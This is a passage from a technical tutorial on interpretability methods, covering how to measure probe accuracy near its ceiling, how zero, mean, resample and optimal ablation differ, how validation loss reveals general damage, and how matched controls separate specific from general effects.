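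Balanced accuracy puts the floor back at chance, but researchers should also weight the classes equally when they fit the probe. In the nine-to-one example, the threshold that gives 90.1% overall has a balanced accuracy of only 52.1%. Researchers can also use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with z = +1 scores higher than one with z = −1. AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common each class is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUC of 0.944 to show that its probe for telling refusals from wrong answers wasn't just choosing the common label. But AUC reaches its ceiling sooner than accuracy does. In the Gaussian example it equals Φ(√2 m/s), which is already 99.8% at m/s = 2.

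### Variables that are easy to read from the input

Some variables are so easy to compute from the input that a probe can read them almost perfectly after one layer. For example, bracket depth in Dyck-2 is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. This is a linear function of the two counts, so a linear probe can read depth from any layer that computes them.

A transformer can compute the nesting depth of brackets in its first layer. Jiang found that all four attention heads in that layer spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, which gives something close to an average of the opening and closing brackets. The MLP then extracts the depth. A probe after this layer was about 99% accurate, so the other three layers could raise accuracy by at most about one percentage point in total.

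Suppose an experimenter now probes the last layer and ablates a head in the third. The residual stream still carries the depth from the first layer, so the probe's accuracy stays near 100% unless the ablation disturbs that copy. Probe accuracy would be the same whether the third-layer head is essential for turning depth into the right output or does nothing.

A baseline that uses only features of the input shows how much of a probe's accuracy those features can explain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a baseline built from prompt features for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. On questions about topics from before the model's training cutoff, a probe in the middle layers was more accurate than always guessing the majority label, but most of that advantage disappeared against the prompt-feature baseline.

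### Tied layers

Experimenters often choose the layer where the probe is most accurate and ablate the probe's direction there. If several layers are at the ceiling, the choice among them is arbitrary. In Jiang's Dyck-2 networks, probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two or more consecutive layers in every architecture.

For the four-layer Mamba, the third layer ranked best in two of the four training runs and the fourth layer in the other two. Ablating the probe's direction caused a relative loss in task accuracy of 0.12 to 0.14 in the third layer and 0.000 in the fourth. The average loss over the four runs is about 0.07, with a standard deviation just as large. Jiang points out that this variation comes from comparing different layers, although it looks like variation between the trained networks.

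The most accurate layer can be a poor choice even without an exact tie. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M fine-tuned on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but ablating its direction there caused a relative loss of only 0.7%. Ablating the probe's direction four layers earlier caused a relative loss of 46.3%.

Jiang's remedy is to take the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the maximum. This makes the choice repeatable and finds roughly where z first becomes readable, although the half-point limit is a convention. Sweeping every layer avoids the choice but takes more computation. It also shows when the data can't support a claim about depth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* doesn't treat the peak for one target as evidence about depth, because the layers within one standard deviation of that peak covered nearly the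 whole network.

### Margins and noise tolerance

The standardised margin is the simplest replacement for accuracy, since researchers can compute it from scores they already have. A constant shift in the scores also leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, an ablation changed w·h from z + 5 to z. The frozen probe's accuracy fell to 50%, but the distance between the two classes' scores did not change.

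The link between margin and accuracy depends on the shape of the noise. If a few inputs have extreme scores, m/s can fall a lot while the probe still separates the classes. Plotting the two sets of scores is an easy way to check for this.

Raw margins are less reliable because their size depends on how the researchers fitted the probe. *RAPTOR* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate the training data without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, though it might do worse on held-out data. When the training data are separable, logistic regression can keep reducing its training loss by scaling up the weights, so the size of the scores depends on the penalty for large weights and on when training stops. Dividing by s removes this scale.

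A margin has no natural maximum, so researchers also need to know how large a change is meaningful. For readings of individual neurons, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) draws two sets of prompts from the same distribution and expresses differences as multiples of the disagreement between the two sets. The same could be done for a probe's margin, but it would require a second set of labelled inputs.

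Another way to measure the margin is to add noise until the probe fails. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of a one-billion-parameter language model. A probe that told morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson added Gaussian noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed the trained probe's accuracy below 60%.

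The Gaussian example shows why this can work at the ceiling. If w has length one, adding noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate increases the noise in the score from s to √(s² + σ²). Accuracy falls to 60% when m/√(s² + σ²) is about 0.25. With s = 1, that takes σ = 15.8 when m is 4 and σ = 7.8 when m is 2, so halving the signal about halves the noise needed to bring accuracy down to 60%.

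In practice, the result depends on which noise levels the researcher tries. Reblitz-Richardson mainly used 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded 10 for any layer that never failed. On that grid, the probes with m = 4, m = 2 and m = 1 in the example would all score 10. Testing a finer grid takes little compute, because it only requires running the trained probe again on stored activations.

Noise tolerance also depends on the scale of the activations. In the one-billion-parameter model, activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed the late layers much less. After Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for this, the apparent advantage of late layers fell from 7 to 15 times to about 2 times. Much of the change in noise tolerance after step 4,000 also disappeared, which weakens the evidence that accuracy had missed a real development in this case.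 An ablation can also change the scale of the activations, so comparisons before and after it need the same adjustment.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the sender and receiver shared a trained probe p, the cost would be

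−Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

which is the probe's total log loss in bits. The receiver doesn't have the probe, however, so the full description length also includes the cost of conveying it.

The online code accounts for this indirectly. The sender transmits a small block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides fit the same probe to that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They refit the probe on all the labels sent so far before each further block. If a probe can learn z from few examples, the code is short. Two layers where probes end up equally accurate can therefore have different description lengths if a probe learns faster on one of them.

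The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe. It uses a probe with a probability distribution over its weights and adds a penalty for how far that distribution moves from a starting one, so it requires a different kind of probe and a different training loss. The online code works with an ordinary probe but requires fitting it several times, ten with Voita and Titov's block sizes.

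Voita and Titov tested both codes for measuring description length on ELMo, an early language model, with part-of-speech labels. Accuracy couldn't rank the model's two upper layers because their order changed with the random seed. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Description length was consistently shorter for the first layer, at 85 against 103 kilobits with the variational code and 96 against 115 with the online code. The word-embedding layer was less than four points behind the first layer in accuracy, but its variational code was almost twice as long.

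Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But Voita and Titov compared layers of intact networks, so their results don't show how well the method detects the effect of an ablation. It also applies only to refitted probes, because the code depends on how a probe learns.

### Chance normalisation

Chance normalisation puts tasks with different numbers of classes on one scale:

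normalised accuracy = (a − c)/(1 − c),

where a is the probe's accuracy and c is chance. A value of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Jiang used it to compare Parity, S3 and Dyck-2, which have 2, 6 and 11 classes.

This normalisation is easy to compute, but it only stretches the scale and doesn't restore resolution at the ceiling. It also depends on the right value of c. For Dyck-2, Jiang used 1/11, or 9.1%, although some depths are more common than others. A baseline using only position in the sequence scored 24.2%, so a probe that used only position would have a normalised accuracy of about 0.17.

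Dividing a drop in accuracy by the clean probe's margin above chance can also make a tiny drop look large when the probe is weak. On a balanced two-class task, a fall from 52% to 51% is a relative loss of 0.5, even though it may be sampling error.

### Harder inputs and earlier layers

Experimenters can also keep measuring accuracy but choose inputs on which the clean probe makes some mistakes. Reblitz-Richardson wrote a second set of sentences in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. According to the study, this distinction emerged at about step 5,000, after the probe's accuracy on the easier sentences had levelled off.

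A finer set of labels can have the same effect. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed an image classifier with about 150 layers. Accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, so it could not show differences between later layers, but accuracy on the 300 individual classes kept rising until the end of the network.

Jiang built a harder bracket task by asking which type of bracket was the most recent one still open. The sequences "([" and "[(" have the same depth but different answers. He also matched the test inputs so that neither the token counts nor the last four tokens could predict the answer. In transformers trained on this task, probe accuracy after the four layers was 53%, 73%, 96% and 100%, which leaves room for a drop in the second and third layers. But bracket type is a different variable from depth. In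 transformers trained to output only depth, Jiang's probes for bracket type never exceeded 55% accuracy.

A result on a harder subset applies only to the inputs in that subset, and there are usually fewer of them. With 100 inputs and an accuracy of 84%, the standard error is almost four percentage points. Experimenters should also choose the subset by a rule that doesn't use the probe's results on the test inputs. If they keep the inputs that the clean probe got wrong, some of those errors will be due to chance, and a refitted probe will seem to improve on them whatever the ablation did.

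Moving the probe to an earlier layer can give accuracy room to change without changing the inputs. On Parity, normalised accuracy across the layers of Jiang's four-layer Mamba was 0.11, 0.21, 0.45 and 0.997, so only the last layer was at the ceiling. But an earlier probe can't register anything that happens after it, and the information it reads may not reach the output. For Dyck-2 in the transformer, the experimenter would have to probe inside the first layer, between the attention heads and the MLP.

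## General damage from removing whole layers, and what validation loss shows

Ablating a component can reduce both a frozen probe and a refitted one to chance accuracy even if the component had no special role in computing z, because the ablation may have damaged most of what the network computes, including z. This risk is greatest when researchers remove a whole attention or MLP layer.

### How removing a layer damages unrelated variables

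An attention layer's output is the sum of what all its heads write, and an MLP's output combines contributions from thousands of neurons. Zero-ablating either kind of layer deletes every variable in its output. Suppose one head in a sixteen-head layer carries the subject's number to the verb, while others track the previous word, the topic or an open quotation mark. If a later MLP can't compute z without the previous word, ablating the whole attention layer makes z unreadable, along with everything else that depends on the previous word.

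Removing a layer also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, because training fitted their weights to a residual stream that always included the missing layer's output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers regard zero ablation as aggressive. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disrupt later components that the task needs.

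Removing a large output also causes normalisation to enlarge whatever remains, as in self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that in Pythia-160M, zero-ablating one head could increase the logit difference in favour of the right answer, even though the head's own output supported that answer. Only the final normalisation and the output layer come after this head, so the rescaling must have outweighed the loss of the head.

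Rescaling can also make a frozen probe fail. Suppose a probe reads the normalised activation h through the score w·h. The score is 7 when z is +1 and 3 when z is −1, so the probe's threshold is 5. An earlier layer writes a large vector at right angles to w, which adds nothing to the score. Removing that layer halves the activation's length before normalisation, so normalisation doubles the scores to 14 and 6. Both are above 5, so the frozen probe gives every input the same label and its accuracy falls to 50%, although the layer contained no information about z. A refitted probe would move the threshold to 10 and classify every input correctly. But refitting can't help if the damage has stopped a later layer from computing z.

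Ideally, we could measure how far an ablation moves the activations from their usual range and discount the probe's drop accordingly. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations that the intact model doesn't. They did not test zero ablation, but they showed that even natural values can combine unnaturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Resample ablation mixes values from two inputs in a similar way.

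A large departure isn't always harmful, however. If the next weight matrix W maps an added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the departure doesn't change W's output. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can separate harmful departures from harmless ones. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then intervened on activations to change the models' answers. Two standard distance measures did not reliably identify the interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, their AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. These interventions were meant to produce a particular answer, unlike ablations, but the result suggests distance alone is a poor measure of damage.

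### The choice of replacement value

A component's output can be written as

C(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average over many inputs and δ(x) is the part that varies. As *Thinking Sparks!* points out, zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only δ(x). Later layers may rely on μ even though it contains no information about the input.

As a simplified example, suppose a component outputs 6 when z is +1 and 4 when z is −1, equally often. Suppose also that replacing its output raises the model's loss by the squared difference between the replacement and the true output.

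| Replacement | Value | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Resampled | 6 or 4, at random | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| Best constant | 5 | 1 |

All four replacements remove all the information about z. With the best constant, this raises the loss by only 1. Zero ablation adds another 25 because of the value the experimenter put in. Resampling raises the loss by 2 because it supplies the wrong value half the time, which is worse than supplying a neutral one.

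The mean is the best constant here only because the loss is a squared difference. In a real network, later layers may react badly to an output of 5, since the intact component never produces it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore search for the best constant directly:

a* = argmin_a E[ℒ(M(x; C ← a), M(x))].

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; C ← a) is its prediction when C always outputs a, ℒ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages over inputs from the task. Researchers usually find a* by starting from C's mean output and improving it by gradient descent. C's importance is the loss that remains at a*.

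Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information that the component supplied about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat one input as another or can conflict with information from other components. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information in the component's output about the input, so if one causes more loss than another, the excess must come from spoofing. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. Resampling, for example, draws from many values, and the average loss over those values can't be lower than the loss at the best one.

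Li and Janson found that this excess was large for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task of identifying which of two named people receives something. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By this standard, zero ablation overstated the median component's importance about ninefold and mean ablation about threefold.

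Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each component, so it loses much of the speed that makes ablate-and-probe attractive. The constant depends on the task's inputs and may still distort the computation in later layers somewhat. Because the constant is chosen to minimise the change in the model's output, a frozen probe could still fail for reasons unrelated to z. An experimenter interested in the drop in probe accuracy could instead choose the constant that minimises the probe's log loss.

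### When zero and mean ablation disagree

How much zero and mean ablation differ depends partly on the mean activation μ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the units that responded most to grammatical errors, and correlated the performance drops from one method with those from the other. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, whose units have average activations close to zero, the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

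Switching from zero-ablation to mean-ablation can reverse a conclusion about a single head. An informal experiment from 2026 looked for the source of one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features out of a large set, here about 16,000. The experimenter ran 2,000 artificial sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B, and chose the feature that best distinguished them from control sequences. Zero-ablating head 3 in the same layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, so head 3 looked like the source. Zero-ablating head 6, whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions, cut it by only 12%. But mean-ablating head 3 raised the feature's activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

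The simplest explanation is that the feature depends on head 3's average output and not on how that output varies between sequences. But head 3's role is still not fully clear, because the experimenter calculated the mean over the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition, some of that signal may have survived in the mean. The experiment also covered only one layer of one model and did not include resample ablation.

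Large effects under zero ablation aren't always artefacts. In the same experiment, zeroing head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30%, and so did mean-ablating it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B and found that performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. When the two methods agree like this, spoofing is a less likely explanation. The choice of ablation method can matter more when researchers keep only the circuit and replace everything else than when they remove the circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), it changed the score by thirty points in the first case and seven in the second.

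### Measuring general damage with validation loss

Whatever replacement they use, researchers can check for general damage by running the ablated model on ordinary text and measuring its validation loss. This is the model's average prediction loss on held-out text from the distribution it was trained on:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum covers all N predicted tokens. The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Any increase of 0.1 nats in the loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%, so an ablation that raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1 nats raises perplexity from about 20.1 to 22.2.

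Validation loss has an advantage over measuring how far activations are from their usual values, because it changes only when the model's predictions change. It is also separate from the probe's log loss.

Removing a whole layer doesn't always do much damage. *No Free Swap* (2026) skipped one of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium, and perplexity rose from 19.19 to 20.17, an increase in loss of 0.050 nats. Skipping a second layer as well raised perplexity to 21.45, which puts the loss 0.111 nats above the intact model's.

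Early layers tend to matter more than later ones. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed attention layers one at a time from two larger GPT-2 models and found that removing the first raised perplexity far more than removing a later one. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced individual MLPs with simpler fitted functions and found that even a nearly perfect fit in an early layer could ruin the model's predictions, because later layers are sensitive to small early errors.

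### Comparing probe drops at similar loss

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablated heads in the first layer of the small codeword model. The tables report the model's validation loss on plain language modelling beside its accuracy at reproducing the codeword, and show how to use the two measurements together.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Codeword accuracy | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
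| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Candidate circuit (3, 6, 14 and 15) | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four others (0, 1, 5 and 7) | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| Head 6 alone | 80.7% | 1.740 |
| Head 15 alone | 59.6% | 1.725 |
| All sixteen | 12.9% | 3.963 |

Ablating the whole attention layer lowered accuracy by 71 points, but it also raised validation loss by 2.26 nats, which takes perplexity from about 5.5 to 53. A model that damaged could be expected to fail at almost any task, so the drop in accuracy on its own gives little reason to think that the layer has a special role in the codeword task.

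Removing the four candidate heads lowered accuracy by 69 points but raised the loss by only 0.117 nats. Removing four other heads from the same layer raised the loss by nearly as much, 0.096 nats, and did not lower accuracy. General damage of about that size therefore can't explain the 69-point drop.

Researchers can make the same comparison with a classifier probe. Suppose that ablating one MLP lowers a probe's accuracy from 96% to 70% and raises validation loss by 0.40 nats, and that ablating other MLPs individually raises the loss by 0.35 to 0.45 nats. If those other ablations also lower the probe's accuracy to between 68% and 74%, the first MLP's effect is typical. If they leave the accuracy above 93%, the first MLP has an effect on z that general damage doesn't account for.

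The comparison must leave out components after the probed layer. Ablating them can't affect the probe, so including them would make almost any earlier component look special. It's also best to compare components at similar depths, because a small change in an early layer can disrupt everything after it. If no other ablation raises the loss by a similar amount, the experimenter can partially ablate another component by mixing its normal output with the replacement and adjusting the proportions until the losses match.

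Dividing the drop in accuracy by the rise in loss can be misleading. In Xu's results, removing head 15 alone lowered accuracy by about 1,300 points per nat, while removing all four candidate heads lowered it by about 590. This ratio would rank head 15 above the full circuit, even though the model kept most of its ability without head 15. The ratio is also unstable when the rise in loss is close to zero. Subtracting a penalty for the rise in loss avoids the division but requires deciding how much each nat should count.

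### What validation loss can miss

If z is central to what the model does, removing its true circuit should raise validation loss, so a rise in loss doesn't refute the claim that a component computes z. Jiang's Parity networks are an extreme case, because parity was all they had to output. Without it, such a network can do no better than chance between two equally likely answers, and its loss rises to at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An ablation that breaks the whole network can raise the loss by about as much. Comparing ablations at similar loss won't distinguish removing the parity circuit from breaking the whole network, because every ablation that does serious damage also prevents the network from outputting parity.

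A small rise in average loss can also hide severe damage to a rare ability. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on z, and that an ablation raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 5.1 nats. The probability the model gives the right token falls from about 90% to about 0.6%, but the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, a tenth of the increase from skipping one layer in GPT-2 Medium.

A small average rise in validation loss is evidence against broad damage, but it doesn't show that the ablation was harmless. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five heads cut GSM8K performance by 40.6% but reduced performance on a set of general tasks by only 1.0%. That difference is encouraging for someone looking for a mathematics circuit, but the average would mislead someone who assumed that the ablated model was otherwise intact.

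Researchers can report the loss separately for different kinds of token. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) did this after zeroing the last MLP in GPT-2 Small, grouping tokens by how many of seven selected neurons agreed. Perplexity rose by 10.1% where all seven agreed and by 43.3% where none did, but the latter group made up only about 2% of the text and so had little effect on the average. A researcher studying z would instead group tokens by whether predicting the next token requires z, and would choose the groups before looking at the effect of the ablation.

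Task loss is the model's loss on inputs where the right output depends on z. Comparing it with the loss on unrelated inputs, which are similar but have a right output that doesn't depend on z, helps separate specific damage from general damage. For subject number, the task inputs could be sentences that continue with a present-tense verb, such as "The keys near the cabinet fall". The unrelated inputs could use the same subjects with a past-tense verb, since "fell" is the same for singular and plural subjects. If an ablation raises the loss by 2 nats on "fall" and by 0.1 nats on "fell", it has mainly damaged number agreement. If it raises both by 2 nats, the damage is general.

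This comparison also works when z is common enough to affect the overall validation loss. But it requires inputs that don't depend on z, and a network trained only on Parity has no such inputs. Even a clean result would not show that the component computes z, because a head that only carries the subject's number to the verb would produce the same result.

Experimenters can also reduce general damage by ablating a head, a neuron or a single direction instead of a whole layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits at two sizes, using six tasks and five language models. The larger circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs. At that size, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on the task by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of choosing the components, the gap was 5.4 points.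 Removing these circuits did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, so the circuits were important to the models, but they were hardly specific to one task. They also shared many MLPs.

When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit. However, the neurons needed for a task mostly differed from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A neuron-level ablation can therefore be specific to a task and still miss most of what the model uses on any one input.

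An ablation can also be too small to reveal a circuit, if a second copy of z or other heads compensate for what was removed. In Xu's model, head 15 had the largest effect of the four candidates, but accuracy was still 59.6% without it. Accuracy fell to 15.1% when all four were removed. Removing the layer's other twelve heads as well lowered accuracy by only another two points and added 2.14 nats to the validation loss.

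## Matched controls

In Xu's codeword model, removing four candidate heads from the first layer destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task, while removing four other heads from that layer did not. The second ablation is a matched control, meaning that it is the same as the tested ablation in every respect except the one the claim is about. Neither the number of heads nor their depth can explain the difference, because both were the same. But a control rules out only explanations based on the factors it holds fixed. A drop in probe accuracy usually has several possible explanations, so one control is rarely enough.

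### The probe learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from the labels rather than from anything the network computed. For instance, a part-of-speech probe that can identify the input word can memorise that "the" is a determiner, whether or not the network represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each distinct word and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. They drew the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and on words missing from its training data it can only guess. They then defined

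probe selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP can memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it learns real ones. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a large MLP was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

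Memorisation matters for ablation because a refitted probe learns the labels afresh. Suppose an ablation destroys all the part-of-speech information the network has computed from context, but leaves the identity of each word readable. A refitted MLP could memorise each word's tag and lose very little accuracy. Running the control task before and after the ablation can expose this. It can also show when a drop in accuracy may not reflect lost information about parts of speech. If accuracy on the real tags falls from 97% to 90% while accuracy on the random tags falls from 71% to 64%, selectivity hasn't changed, and the loss of word identity may be enough to explain the drop.

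Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that received ELMo's word embeddings. Like Cao and colleagues' test with a reset BERT encoder, this control checks whether the embeddings and the architecture supply the information without training. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang conclude that word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there must rely more on something the network learned.

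Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this objection. The same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second, so the score depends on the activations too. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show what the probe relied on, as the survey *Understanding AI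 from the Inside* (2026) also says, and it isn't evidence that the network lacks the variable.

Control labels should preserve any shortcut the probe might use, and word identity is only one such shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by telling early states from late ones. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between each label and its state. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

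*Refit the Probe* shuffles labels similarly, giving each sequence the full series of labels from another. On Dyck-2 this preserves the link between position and depth, since no sequence can be ten brackets deep at its second token. Control probes scored about 24%, the same as the position-only baseline, while the real probes reached 100%. On Parity, control probes scored 50% and real probes 100%. Selectivity was therefore about 76 points on Dyck-2 and 50 on Parity, but the Parity probes were not worse, because 50 points is the most that a balanced binary variable allows.

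### Any ablation this large would do it

A selective probe can still lose accuracy simply because the experimenter removed a lot of the network. To test for this, researchers ablate random components that match the candidate circuit in number, type and layer. If the candidate consists of three heads in layer 4, two heads in layer 7 and fifty neurons in layer 9, each control ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads or neurons in each of those layers. The replacement values, the inputs and the procedure for refitting the probe stay the same. If the candidate includes a whole MLP, its layer has no other MLP to use as a control. The closest substitute is the MLP of a neighbouring layer, which is a looser match.

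Experimenters also have to decide whether the random sets may include parts of the candidate. A layer of sixteen heads contains 1,820 possible groups of four, and 1,325 of them share at least one head with a four-head candidate. If experimenters draw from all 1,820, most controls will remove part of the supposed circuit and may do some damage for that reason. Drawing only from the other twelve heads gives a cleaner comparison with the rest of the layer, but it makes the candidate look more exceptional.

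A random control must be the same size as the subspace being tested, because the damage from random removal can rise steeply with the number of dimensions removed. In the Dyck-2 transformer, Jiang compared the relative loss in task accuracy from removing the subspace found by iterative nullspace projection with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

| Directions removed | Probe subspace | Random subspace |
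|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

The random control accounts for hardly any of the loss when 32 directions are removed, but more than half when 100 are removed. An experimenter who removed 100 probe directions but used only 32 random ones as the control would attribute a 0.894 loss in relative accuracy to the probe's directions, when the matched difference is 0.346.

Much of this follows from geometry. In a d-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of any vector's squared length. Removing 32 random directions out of 128 therefore removes about a quarter of any signal's squared length, and removing 100 removes about 78%. At 100, the control deletes most of z along with most of everything else, so it can no longer represent an ablation that spares z. This is why Jiang reads the Dyck-2 results at 32 directions. Even at 32, the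 control sometimes does substantial damage. In the LSTM, removing random subspaces lowered performance by 0.281, compared with 0.571 for the probe subspace, so the evidence there is much weaker.

Matched random subspaces can also show that a probe's directions matter no more than random ones. Jiang removed the probe's one direction from Mamba-130M fine-tuned on Parity, and at 22 of the 24 layers this did no more damage than removing a random direction.

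### The direction just carried more variance

Removing one direction may change the activations far more than removing another, even though both ablations remove a single direction. Jiang calls the variance of h·w across inputs the energy of the direction w, where w is a unit vector. Ablating a high-energy direction removes more of the variation between inputs, so it might hurt the model's performance even if the direction is unrelated to z.

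To rule out this explanation, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose energy was closest to the probe direction's, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. In all 32 cases, ablating these energy-matched directions lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004. So where ablating the probe's direction noticeably lowered accuracy, the amount of variance removed was apparently not the reason.

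The matching may have been looser than the 20% target suggests. In most cases the probe's direction carried tens of times as much energy as a random one. Even in the most favourable case, where all the variance lies along a single axis, fewer than one random direction in 100,000 would have twenty times the average energy. Jiang's procedure widened the limit when fewer than 200 directions qualified, and it must often have done so when the probe's direction had this much energy. A stricter control would build each direction by mixing a random direction with a high-variance axis, at right angles to the probe's direction, until its energy matches the probe's.

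An ablation can also remove too little energy to be informative. Jiang fitted probes on standardised activations, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then divided the probe weights by the same standard deviations to convert them back to the original coordinates. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives each a weight of 1 after standardisation. Its weights on the original activations are then 0.1 and 10, so its direction lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies. Removing that direction removes a variance of about 0.02, compared with an average of about 50 for a random direction.

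Something like this happened in the pretrained Mamba on Parity. The probe's direction carried on average 1.0 times the energy of a random direction, or about 1/768 of the total variance, and ablating it reduced relative accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang could learn little about parity from that near-zero result, and erasing a larger subspace from the same model did far more damage. He now sets aside any single-direction result where the probe's direction has less than three times the energy of a random one.

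### The ablation hurts everything

Ablating random components shows whether removing something else would have lowered the same probe's accuracy, but not whether removing the candidate also makes other variables unreadable. The experimenter needs to test that with probes for variables unrelated to z, trained on the same layer and tested under the same ablation. If a head seems to carry the subject's number, for example, the control variables might be the tense of an earlier verb and whether a quotation is still open.

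The probes for unrelated variables should match the main probe in clean accuracy, so that the same proportional damage lowers their accuracy equally. Suppose the probe for z is 96% accurate and the probe for an unrelated variable u is 99.9% accurate. In the Gaussian model used earlier, their standardised margins are 1.75 and 3.09. An ablation that halves both margins lowers accuracy to 81% for z and 94% for u. The drops are 15 points and 6 points, which looks like specific damage to z even though the ablation weakened both signals by the same proportion. If the probe for u had also started at 96%, both would have fallen to 81%.

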